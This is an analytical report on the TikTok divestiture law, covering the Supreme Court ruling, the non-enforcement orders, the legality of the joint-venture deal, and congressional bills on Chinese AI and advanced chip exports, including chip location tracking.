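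Justice Gorsuch still voted to uphold the law because of the data TikTok could collect. When a user lets TikTok read a phone's contact list, the app can collect names, photographs and notes about people who never signed up. In his view, a warning label would do nothing for those people, and criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would not deter Chinese agents. Policing a ban on data exports might require the government to monitor Americans' data itself. Gorsuch called his views tentative and said he could not be as certain as he would like after so little time to consider the case.

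The judges therefore reached the same result in several ways:

| Opinion | Did the First Amendment apply? | Test | Reason that sustained the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit majority | Yes | Strict, by assumption | Data and manipulation, each sufficient |
| Srinivasan, D.C. Circuit | Yes, for American users | Intermediate | Data and manipulation |
| Supreme Court | Assumed | Intermediate | Data |
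| Sotomayor | Yes | Intermediate | Data |
| Gorsuch | Yes | Left open | Data |

Every opinion accepted the data argument, but only the D.C. Circuit's judges also accepted the argument about manipulation. A future government that wants to rely on the manipulation argument therefore has no Supreme Court ruling to support it.

### A deliberately narrow ruling

The justices warned against reading their decision too broadly. They noted that they had little time to decide the case, and they quoted advice from 1944, when the new technologies were aeroplanes and radio, that courts should take care not to "embarrass the future." They also observed that companies of all kinds collect data, and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry and separate considerations."

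The ruling is also narrow in a technical sense, because the Court decided only that the law was valid as applied to TikTok, ByteDance and the users who sued. It did not rule on the general designation power. The D.C. Circuit had held that TikTok could not challenge that power, because no president had used it. The next company to face it could raise arguments that TikTok could not, including one about the exclusion for review apps. The Congressional Research Service adds that app stores and hosting companies were not parties to the case and could still claim that enforcement violates their own rights.

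### The criticism and the replies

The most developed criticism, the Harvard Law Review's *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), argues that the Court created a loophole. If one bad motive no longer triggers strict scrutiny, a government that wants to silence a platform only has to find a second, respectable reason. A future administration could shut down 4chan, an anonymous message board popular with the far right, and say it was fighting crime.

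The article relies on two earlier cases. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), about the volume of outdoor concerts, the Supreme Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration" in deciding whether a rule is neutral. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The justices disagreed about whether Congress had a content-based motive, but on the article's reading they all assumed that such a motive would bring strict scrutiny. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote there that the Court had never let a good reason excuse partial reliance on a bad one.

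O'Connor's statement did not bind the Court in 2025 because she was writing separately and partly in dissent, and the Harvard Law Review article concedes that no precedent directly settled the question. The Court also required more than a respectable reason, since the government had to point to a record showing that Congress would have passed the same law without the suspect motive. A message board with no foreign owner and no comparable history of official concern would be a much harder case.

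The second answer depends on how strictly courts apply it, and here the Court applied it leniently, looking no further than a committee report and two votes. The article cites commentators who doubt that concern about data was the real reason for the law, and it mentions Gallagher's remark that the bill was dead until the Hamas attack. The justices could not have considered that remark, because he made it a month after the ruling. In any case, courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid law because of what individual members of Congress say about their motives.

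Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan of the D.C. Circuit gave the best defence of the result, though the Supreme Court did not adopt it. He argued that even the fear of manipulation did not depend on the videos' content, because Congress objected to secret control by China. China might want to promote truthful videos on a divisive American issue, or even anti-Chinese videos that would give it a grievance to justify some hostile act. The law would stop all of this equally, and it would leave Beijing free to post its own propaganda on TikTok after a sale.

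Srinivasan also showed that Congress had long restricted foreign control of communications. From 1912 it gave radio licences only to American citizens and companies. In 1927 it refused them to any company with a fifth of its stock owned by foreigners, the same proportion as in the TikTok law. In 1934 it extended the limits to foreign parent companies, after the Navy warned of espionage and "subversive propaganda". More recently the Federal Communications Commission revoked the licences of Chinese-controlled telephone carriers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because the Supreme Court has allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of the internet. Srinivasan answered that Congress had restricted foreign control of telephone lines too, and that some dangers, such as the collection of users' data, are far greater with modern media than with broadcasting.

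Another objection is that the law is censorship, whatever the reason for it. Law professor Eric Goldman's *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* takes this view of the first ruling. He found the ruling troubling because it showed how flexible judges' attitudes towards censorship and free speech are. The creators had relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda". Srinivasan distinguished the two cases because the readers in *Lamont* had to identify themselves to the government and knew what they were ordering. TikTok's users can't tell whether anyone in Beijing has adjusted their feed, so nobody can answer the propaganda openly.

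That is a good reply on manipulation, but it does not help people who lose an app they like because its owner refuses to sell. The judges blamed China for that loss. Which government is responsible makes little difference to a creator whose income depends on TikTok.

On balance, the critics have a stronger case against the Supreme Court's reasoning than against its result. The justices could have upheld the law under strict scrutiny, as the D.C. Circuit did, or relied on the history of foreign ownership rules, as Srinivasan did. Either approach would have limited the decision more firmly to cases involving foreign adversaries. Instead, they chose a test of motive that governments can try to use in cases with no foreign element.

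### How lower courts have used the ruling

State governments tried to use the ruling almost immediately. Many states have passed laws to keep children off social media, and these laws raise similar questions about which legal test applies.

Florida's law bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with certain addictive features, such as infinite scrolling, and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A trial judge blocked the law, but in November 2025 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama let the state enforce it while the case continued. Judge Branch (2025), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, took her definitions of the two tests from the TikTok ruling, partly through an earlier 2025 case about a Jacksonville ordinance. She found the Florida law content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that the state would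 probably win. The industry objected that the law didn't cover other addictive products, and she cited the TikTok ruling for the point that a government need not solve a whole problem at once.

Florida also argued that its law, like the TikTok law, affected speech so indirectly that the First Amendment might not apply. Branch would not go that far. The Supreme Court had raised that possibility partly because the TikTok law targeted a foreign government that Congress had declared an adversary, and even then it had not decided whether the First Amendment applied. Her order is preliminary, so the court could still rule differently on Florida's law.

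The ruling has also helped challengers of platform laws. Ohio requires a parent's consent before children under 16 can use many online services. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Ohio argued that its law regulated contracts, not speech. Judge Eric Clay quoted the TikTok ruling to show that limits on a platform do burden speech. He then applied strict scrutiny because the Ohio law exempts certain news sites and directs officials to consider a site's subject matter. The TikTok law's exclusion for review apps has the same weakness, which the Supreme Court avoided examining. Clay still thought that Ohio's law passed strict scrutiny, given the evidence of harm to children. His lead opinion did not have majority support, so other courts may give it less weight.

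Opponents of these state laws want courts to disregard the TikTok ruling. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that generally opposes internet regulation, told a federal appeals court in January that the ruling was irrelevant to Arkansas's social media law, and in May it told another court the same about Virginia's. It argued that both laws target particular speakers and content, and so call for strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service had predicted in January 2025 that courts might scrutinize speech restrictions more closely when legislators cannot cite national security. So far lower courts have readily used the Supreme Court's general tests, but the Florida case suggests that they will be slower to extend what it said about foreign adversaries to laws that don't involve one.

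## What happened after the deadline passed?

The prohibitions took effect on time, but the government declined to enforce them for just over a year. During that time Trump brokered a deal that cut ByteDance's stake in the American app to 19.9 per cent, and he determined that the deal was a qualified divestiture. The joint venture appears to meet the law's limit on foreign ownership. It probably does not meet the requirement to end operational ties with ByteDance, though the parties have published too little of their agreement for outsiders to be sure. By December 2026 no court had ruled on the non-enforcement or on the deal.

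### A shutdown of less than a day

The deadline fell on 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day in office, and his administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok blocked its American users on the evening of 18 January anyway. The law did not require TikTok to do this, but TikTok could not run without its hosting companies. The administration's statement gave those companies little protection, because a later Attorney General could still act on a violation until 2030.

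On 19 January Trump promised an executive order delaying the ban, and TikTok began restoring service the same day. Apple and Google were more cautious. The Congressional Research Service noted that neither company made the app available for download again at that point, and quoted a senator's warning of "hundreds of billions of dollars of ruinous liability". Both companies returned the app to their stores in mid-February, after the Justice Department wrote to reassure them. For nearly four weeks, existing users could watch videos as before, but nobody could newly install the app. The law did not restrict Americans' use of TikTok again.

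### Five orders instead of one extension

Trump signed the first non-enforcement order on 20 January, a few hours into his term, and followed it with four more.

| Order signed | Length | Non-enforcement until |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 75 days | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 75 days | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 90 days | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 90 days | 16 December 2025 |
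| 25 September 2025 | 120 days | Late January 2026 |

The lengths add up to 450 days, and Net Influencer reported that a lawsuit against the deal put the total at more than 450. That overstates the delay, because the fifth order began 82 days before the fourth ran out. Counting from the deadline to the closing of the deal gives a better figure:

19 January 2025 to 22 January 2026 = 368 days

368 ÷ 90 = about 4 times the longest extension the law allows

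Trump never used the extension Congress had provided. The Congressional Research Service noted that his first order did not cite that part of the law or claim any progress towards a sale. John Yoo, a law professor best known for defending broad presidential powers, argued in a Fox News article that the extension was no longer available. He compared Trump to a professor granting a student more time after the paper was due. He added that Trump could not have certified any of the three things the law requires, because TikTok had refused every offer to buy it.

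Yoo was right about the requirement for binding contracts. TikTok did not agree to the sale until December 2025, about eight months after the longest possible extension would have run out. Trump therefore needed another legal basis to keep the app available.

### The theory in the Attorney General's letters

Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, set out that basis in letters of 5 April 2025 to TikTok's American suppliers, collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). She read Article II of the Constitution as making the president responsible for national security and foreign policy. Trump had determined that abruptly shutting TikTok down would interfere with those duties, and Bondi had concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" the president's core powers in these fields. She therefore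 told each company that it had not violated the law and had incurred no liability.

Bondi went much further than ordinary non-enforcement, because in her view the president's judgement about foreign policy limited what the law prohibited. On that theory a president could suspend almost any national security statute by finding that it interfered with his foreign policy, including one that Congress had passed to limit him. A prosecutor who declines to bring a case leaves the law unchanged, and a successor can still bring the case. The Congressional Research Service explained that courts generally accept such decisions, although lower courts have sometimes reviewed broad non-enforcement policies and even struck them down.

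Bondi's theory looks weak. The Constitution obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but she cited his duty to "take care of the national security and foreign affairs" of the country. Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld its use of that power in the TikTok law 78 days before she wrote.

The best argument on her side is a practical one, that a shutdown might have ended Trump's talks with Beijing. He had to negotiate because Chinese export restrictions meant that any sale including the algorithm needed China's consent. But Congress had already considered how much time a president might need for a sale and settled on 90 days.

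Bondi also told Apple and Google that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them over TikTok for the period of the orders. She based this on her authority as Attorney General over government litigation and her power to settle cases. Her letters to Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly and Microsoft contain no such release. Apple and Google may have received the release because they had already shown that they would remove the app if they felt exposed to legal risk.

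In a settlement, each side normally gives something up, but the letters to Apple and Google do not mention anything that either company gave in return. Bondi also gave up some claims in advance, since she wrote on 5 April and the release covered conduct up to 19 June. A later Attorney General might argue that such a promise is not binding. The companies would reply that they had relied on the government's word, and a judge would probably have some sympathy. If the five-year limit applies as government lawyers described it, the question will stay open until January 2031 for conduct in the last days before the deal closed.

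### Why hardly anyone had standing to sue

Someone who believes the president is breaking the law can sue in federal court only if they have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's conduct caused and that a ruling could remedy. Non-enforcement caused very few people that kind of injury. TikTok and its users kept the app, and its suppliers kept a customer. Members of Congress generally cannot sue the executive for ignoring a law they voted for. A person worried about Chinese access to American data would have had trouble proving that China had taken theirs.

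TikTok's competitors had the best legal claim, because they were losing viewers and advertising to an app that should have been unavailable. None of the large ones appears to have sued. Suing would have been awkward for Google, which was distributing TikTok under Bondi's assurances, and any large technology company had reasons not to challenge the administration over one of the president's priorities.

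Bondi also discouraged private cases. In most of the letters, she said the department would intervene in litigation to protect the Attorney General's "exclusive authority" to enforce the law. The law requires the Attorney General to investigate potential violations, but according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026), the department took no public action to investigate.

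As a result, nobody tested Bondi's theory in court while the orders were in force. The Supreme Court had upheld the law because Congress could reasonably want to cut off China's access to Americans' data quickly. ByteDance then kept full ownership of the app for another year, and no case gave the judges a chance to ask why the government could wait to act on the danger it had described.

### Who bought the American business

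The buyers paid $14 billion for TikTok's American business, according to Net Influencer. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has three managing investors: Oracle, the private-equity group Silver Lake, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Each holds 15 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal*. The other investors include the computer executive Michael Dell's personal investment firm and affiliates of the firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna, the latter Jeff Yass's.

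OPB reported that some of the buyers had helped raise money for Trump's campaign or had invested in his family's businesses. These ties give people a reason to want someone other than the president to check whether the deal meets the law's requirements, though they do not affect whether it does.

### Is ByteDance below the ownership limit?

The venture's shares divide as follows:

Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX: 3 × 15% = 45%

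ByteDance: 19.9%

All other investors: 100% − 45% − 19.9% = 35.1%

ByteDance's stake is just under the law's 20 per cent limit. MGX's stake does not count towards that limit because the United Arab Emirates is not a foreign adversary. At least 34.9 per cent of the venture is foreign-owned, which makes it considerably less American than some of the publicity suggested, but Congress did not require an all-American company.

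The margin is thin, though. The limit applies to the combined direct and indirect stakes of all owners from the four countries. If Chinese investors held another 0.1 per cent through one of the other shareholders, the total would reach 20 per cent. No public evidence suggests that they do, but the parties have not published a full list of each investor's backers.

The venture must also be free of Chinese direction or control. ByteDance kept a seat on the board, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the petition against the deal. The government responds that most of the directors are American and that ByteDance has too few votes to change the board's membership. One seat does not amount to control, so on the public evidence the venture satisfies the ownership part of the law.

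ByteDance's share of the profits may be much larger than its share of the company. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *House China Panel Chair Seeks ‘Urgent Briefing’ on TikTok Deal* (2025) relayed a report that ByteDance would receive about half of TikTok's American profit, though the deal closed four months later and the final terms may differ. Such an arrangement would not breach the ownership limit, which applies only to shares. But a shareholder with a fifth of the company would normally get half the profit only by supplying something else, such as technology or services, and that would raise questions under the law's other requirement.

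### Who holds the algorithm, and who retrains it?

A qualifying sale must also end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The petitioners say that ByteDance still owns TikTok's algorithm. That can be true even if, as the government emphasises, the joint venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" it on American users' data.

Engineers write a recommendation system's code, which determines what the system measures and how it ranks videos. Training then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its predictions fit what users have watched and liked. When the joint venture retrains the algorithm on American data, it replaces those numbers, but this does not change who owns the code or who designed the system. Retraining should reduce ByteDance's influence over what Americans see, provided that the venture controls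 the training and can inspect the code.

If ByteDance still owns the algorithm, the venture must be using it with ByteDance's permission, presumably under a licence. Whether that counts as cooperation depends on the terms. The government could reasonably argue that it doesn't if ByteDance handed over one copy and the venture now runs and changes it alone. That argument would be weak if ByteDance supplies updates, helps with repairs or can refuse changes. In an amended petition, the investors and a former employee allege that the American and global businesses share software systems, AI models and staff. If true, this would undermine the government's argument, but no court has tested the allegation.

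The licence could largely settle this, but the parties have not published it. Reuters reported in July 2026 that ByteDance had disclosed few details of the deal (Rozen 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*).

### Who controls the data?

The same requirement rules out data-sharing agreements, and the government's case is stronger on this point. The joint venture's top lawyer, AnnaLou Tirol, told the White House in March 2026 that the venture controls sensitive American user data and keeps it in Oracle's American cloud. External ByteDance staff and systems may not directly access or retrieve data from there, and American cybersecurity firms audit the arrangements.

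The promised rule against ByteDance retrieving data directly would not by itself stop the venture from sending data to ByteDance, and the promise about sensitive data may not cover other data. The amended petition alleges that ByteDance still receives aggregated data about American users, which is combined to describe groups instead of individuals. Aggregated data is much less useful for blackmail or espionage than a list of someone's contacts, but Congress made no exception for it.

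The arrangements also look much like Project Texas, which relied on Oracle too and which officials had rejected in 2022. The main improvements are that ByteDance no longer owns most of the American company and that the venture is retraining the algorithm itself. But unless the venture can operate without ByteDance's engineers, these changes don't address the objection that ByteDance would still be running the software.

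### Who runs advertising and shopping?

The government's case is weakest on ByteDance's remaining role in the American business. According to the petition, ByteDance continues to operate TikTok's American e-commerce and marketing. Levine (2026) likewise reported in *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* that ByteDance controls the most valuable parts of the American business. A summary of the venture's duties in *The Information* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists protecting user data, securing the algorithm and moderating content, but not selling advertisements or goods.

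A shopping service inside the app has to work with the feed, the accounts and the payment systems every day. Advertising depends on knowing which ads each user is likely to respond to. It is hard to see how ByteDance could run these businesses without an operational relationship with the American app. Using US-registered subsidiaries would not help, because ByteDance would own more than 20 per cent of those too.

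The government could argue that "United States operations" means only the operations the joint venture took over, which would exclude ByteDance's advertising business. This reading would defeat much of the purpose of the requirement, because an owner could keep any part of the app by leaving it out of the sale.

Republicans raised the problem as soon as Trump announced the plan. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had succeeded Gallagher as chair of the House select committee on China, asked for an urgent briefing. He said the law barred operational ties with ByteDance and cooperation on the algorithm, and he promised "full oversight" of the agreement.

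### The president's determination

In his order of 25 September 2025, Trump determined that the plan met the law's conditions. He reasoned that ByteDance would own less than 20 per cent of a company that Americans would control, and that the company would follow rules protecting Americans' data and national security.

This gives the government its strongest legal argument. Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on national security, and Congress relied on his judgement without setting a standard of proof. A court might well uphold the determination even if the judges would have decided differently.

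The timing is a weakness, however. When Trump approved a plan in September, there was no signed contract to compare with the law's requirements. The parties did not agree to the sale until December or complete it until January. Whether he made any further determination when the deal closed is now part of a lawsuit.

### The investors' lawsuit

The two software engineers who challenged the deal in March 2026, Zhaocheng Tan and Garrett Reid, own shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta. Their lawyer is Brendan Ballou of the Public Integrity Project, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity* (2026). They argue that the deal "facially violated the TikTok Law", meaning that its basic terms are enough to show that it is illegal (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). They want the D.C.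 Circuit to declare the delays and the sale unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate violations.

In April they added a third petitioner, a former ByteDance employee whom the court allowed to remain anonymous. Tan, Reid and Doe's *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (2026) describes him as a whistleblower. The amended petition also alleges that Trump turned down a rival bid that complied with the law and was worth $6 billion more, because the rival bidders had not contributed to him financially. This is an allegation by people suing him, but if true, it would undermine the idea that he had to accept a flawed deal to keep the app running.

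The government says none of the three has standing. Shareholders usually cannot sue over harm to a company they own part of, and the government also calls the investors' losses speculative. It blames the former employee's dismissal on his employer. The petitioners reply that they lost money, that the employee lost his job and that ByteDance is illegally receiving their data. They add that courts have sometimes let shareholders challenge government actions for reasons of public policy.

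The two sides also disagree about whether the 90-day limit runs from Trump's approval of the plan or from the closing of the deal:

Government: 25 September 2025 to 5 March 2026 = 161 days

Petitioners: 22 January 2026 to 5 March 2026 = 42 days

If the government is right, the period for bringing a challenge ended on 24 December 2025, 29 days before the deal closed. Anyone who objected would have had to sue before closing, and the government could then have called the case premature. The petitioners' date is therefore more sensible, though it does not solve their problems with standing.

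The D.C. Circuit has not ruled on these arguments. On 20 July it referred the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the main case. In August it gave the government until 20 October to file an index of the record behind its decision. The record could give outsiders their first good view of what officials examined before Trump approved the deal. The case was still open in mid-November.

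### The opinion on government devices

The government's fullest public defence of the joint venture comes from a dispute over a different law, the 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices. In an opinion of 16 July 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that this ban does not cover the new American app.

The 2022 act bans "the social networking service TikTok", along with any successor that ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides. The government's lawyers first had to explain why this ban did not cover an app called TikTok. They argued that "TikTok" in the act means only the version that ByteDance or one of its companies developed or provided, because a word takes its meaning from the words around it and Congress was concerned with software tied to ByteDance.

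They then argued that ByteDance no longer does either. The joint venture provides the app and is revising the algorithm, so they would not attribute the current code to ByteDance. The remaining question was whether ByteDance still "owned" the venture. The lawyers gave three reasons why "owned" should mean holding a controlling stake. People do not say that someone with a few shares in Meta owns Meta. The TikTok law, which Congress passed later, sets its ownership limit at 20 per cent. And a shareholder without control could not force the company to hand over data.

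The lawyers also acknowledged the objection that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones, since it put an exemption for qualified divestitures in the TikTok law but not in the device ban. They accepted that comparing the two laws could support either side.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argues that Congress banned TikTok by name, that users never had to download a different app after the sale, and that Congress should repeal the ban if it now considers the app safe. This is a persuasive objection to the government's reading of the word "TikTok". The government's reading of "owned" is easier to defend, but the opinion supports it by quoting a court's view that people could reasonably regard a company's largest shareholder as its owner. That precedent is awkward because ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake is larger than that of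 any one managing investor. The lawyers got around this by adding the three managing investors' stakes together.

The opinion has two more serious limits on the question of whether the deal was lawful. First, the lawyers assumed that a qualified divestiture had taken place. They quoted the TikTok law's ban on operational relationships but never applied it to the joint venture, and they did not discuss advertising or shopping. Second, they took their facts from Tirol's letter, and therefore from the company whose independence was in question. They conceded that their reading of "owned" might not hold if the facts were different.

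The decision to allow the app came before the published reasoning. The office gave its first advice on 3 February and approved the app on 10 March, four days after Tirol's letter. The White House then told agencies that their staff could install it. Vought did not withdraw the budget office's instructions to remove TikTok from federal devices until 10 August, in a three-sentence memo. Agencies may still ban the app for their own reasons, such as keeping employees from watching videos at work.

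### Congress tries to question the company

Moolenaar said in 2025 that he would bring the joint venture's leaders before his committee in 2026. In July 2026 Rozen reported that Will Farrell, the venture's chief security officer, would appear on 15 September. It would have been the first public testimony in the House by an executive of the American company since the deal. Adam Presser, the venture's chief executive, was not due to attend.

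TikTok withdrew on 27 August. Moolenaar told Levine that the company had cited a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, and had said it could not answer questions about child safety while it faced litigation of its own. He replied that no part of the session concerned children. He also said he did not know whether the American company or ByteDance had ordered the withdrawal. A committee chairman should not have to guess if the two businesses are independent, though his uncertainty does not prove that ByteDance gave the order.

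Reports give different dates for the cancelled session. *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026), a statement by the House Select Committee on China, refers to a September roundtable, and both Rozen and Levine give 15 September. Kommersant, relaying a report from the technology news site The Information, places the session in August. TikTok pulled out that month, after the committee had spent five months negotiating the appearance.

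According to Kommersant, TikTok has agreed to a public roundtable on 15 December 2026, where committee members plan to ask about Chinese influence over the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data. The most useful questions would be about the licence, the staff and systems the two businesses share, and the money that goes to ByteDance. Even damaging answers would not undo the deal, because the committee can publicise a breach of the law but cannot enforce the law or withdraw the president's determination.

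### How much the law left to one person

Congress wrote detailed conditions for a sale but relied on the president, and an Attorney General who works for him, to apply them. The sponsors had reason to expect a president to be tougher on ByteDance than the courts or the company's lobbyists would be. They prepared for an owner who would try to evade the law, but not for a president who wanted to keep the app available.

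The law requires less explanation when a president clears an app than when he restricts one. To designate an app under the law's general power, he must issue a public notice and submit a report to Congress. After a sale, he does not have to publish the agreement or explain how it meets each of the law's conditions.

This discretion had some benefits. If Trump had enforced the law strictly, 170 million Americans would probably have lost the app, since no sale was ready. Instead, ByteDance gave up four-fifths of the American business, which it had refused to do for years. The threat of penalties led Apple and Google to remove the app, and it probably helped persuade ByteDance to negotiate. But each new order made the threat less believable, so ByteDance had less reason to give up the algorithm or the advertising business.

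Congress could have kept the law's flexibility and still made the result easier to check. It could have required the president to publish his reasons and the main terms of the sale, or asked an independent body to certify that the operational ties had ended. It could also have given competitors an explicit right to sue, though they would still have had to show an injury. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service told members that they could change how the law was enforced. These provisions would have been harder to agree on in 2024 because each would have limited the administration that was helping to write the bill.

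## How have AI bills aimed at China fared in Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had limited American investment in Chinese AI and banned some Chinese AI from the Pentagon. It had not yet passed any of the main bills on AI chips, though three were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Bills against Chinese AI tend to pass committee easily and then wait a long time for a final vote. The chip bills were delayed mainly because they would cost American companies money and conflicted with Trump's policy. Bills that would regulate American AI developers regardless of any foreign link have made even less progress.

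### Two measures that became law in 2025

Most of the AI legislation that Congress has passed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, which also contained the BIOSECURE Act. Many of the AI provisions were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but two dealt with Chinese AI.

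The first, which limits American investment, grew out of the FIGHT China Act, a bill introduced in March 2025 to keep American money out of Chinese AI, quantum computing and other technologies with military uses. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the Treasury Department runs the programme, which monitors investments in critical technologies in countries of concern. The Treasury was already restricting some of these investments under an order Biden signed in 2023, so Congress was mostly putting an existing policy into a statute, which later presidents could not withdraw on their own. Investors had also had time to get used to the rules.

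The second stops the Pentagon from acquiring certain foreign AI, including models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable system drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

Two broader bills would cover the whole federal government. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February 2025, would remove DeepSeek's app from federal devices, much as Congress did with TikTok in 2022. The No Adversarial AI Act, sponsored in the House by Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, followed in June 2025. It would require a federal council to publish a list of AI systems from adversary countries, and would bar agencies from buying or using those systems without an exemption, such as one for research.

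Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026, although they would cost American companies little and had no well-organised opponents. They were probably not urgent, because several agencies had already banned DeepSeek from their own devices and the defence bill covered the department where its use worried members most.

### The chip measure that Congress dropped

The same defence bill nearly included a third measure on Chinese AI, the GAIN AI Act. It would have made American chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The House passed its version in September 2025, by 231 to 196, without the GAIN AI Act or two other bills on chips, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Supporters therefore had to get the act into the final bill during negotiations between the House and the Senate.

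The GAIN AI Act failed when negotiators left it out but kept the investment limits, according to MeriTalk. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, had lobbied against the measure with White House support. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind it, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

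The same negotiators considered both measures at the same time, and both were meant to slow Chinese AI. The investment limits confirmed rules that investors already followed, while the GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales by one of the world's most valuable companies, and the president sided with the company.

Negotiators also dropped a proposal to override state AI laws. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold America back in its competition with China, but this did not win over people who wanted to keep their states' laws. Scalise, who had helped to launch the TikTok bill, announced that the defence bill would not include the proposal. MacKenzie writes in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that the opponents included state lawmakers from both parties, parents, unions and faith leaders. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had campaigned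 against the proposal, but the result supports his description of a broad coalition.

### AI OVERWATCH and the president's chip policy

The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but Trump loosened the restrictions. According to Lawfare, his administration argued that America would gain more from selling chips and collecting a 25 per cent tariff than from leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

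Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already responded with a bill, which the committee announced on 19 December 2025 in *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The bill would require a licence to export certain advanced chips and would let Congress review sales to adversary countries the way it reviews arms sales. Mast said it would keep the chips away from "Chinese commie spies", according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*. This is a plain example of foreign-threat framing, which presents a problem as something a hostile state is doing or could do to the country.

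The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, 33 days after the announcement. Supporters had tried to persuade Republicans that they could vote for it without defying Trump. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation gave them a fact sheet arguing that the bill would help Trump's AI plan by speeding up exports to allies. The committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), described the bill as putting the new H200 rule's security requirements into law. Opponents replied that China was not getting the best chips and that selling it older ones would keep it dependent on American technology.

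The version in the 2026 defence negotiations is stronger in one respect because, according to Faisal, it would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell (one generation ahead of the H200) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

The 30-day window may achieve less than the ban. Under the arms sales procedure, Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. If the final text follows that model, opponents of an H200 sale would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by a president who supported the sale.

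### Tracking chips after they leave the country

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 to address smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced AI chips before companies could export them. The department would have 180 days to put the main requirements in place, according to Legis1. Seventeen Republicans and 13 Democrats backed the bill.

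Chip companies could comply in several ways, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They could inspect the buildings where the chips were supposed to be, have customers attest to their location, or make the chips respond to electronic pings. In the usual design for pings, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds:

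200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server, and it may be much closer because networks add delays. The method can therefore show that a chip is still near Singapore, for example, without revealing its exact location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The legislative history on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent. Even so, the committee vote came 315 days after the bill was introduced.

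The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, so the claim depends on Foster's account. If he is right, the industry's main technical objection was weaker than it appeared.

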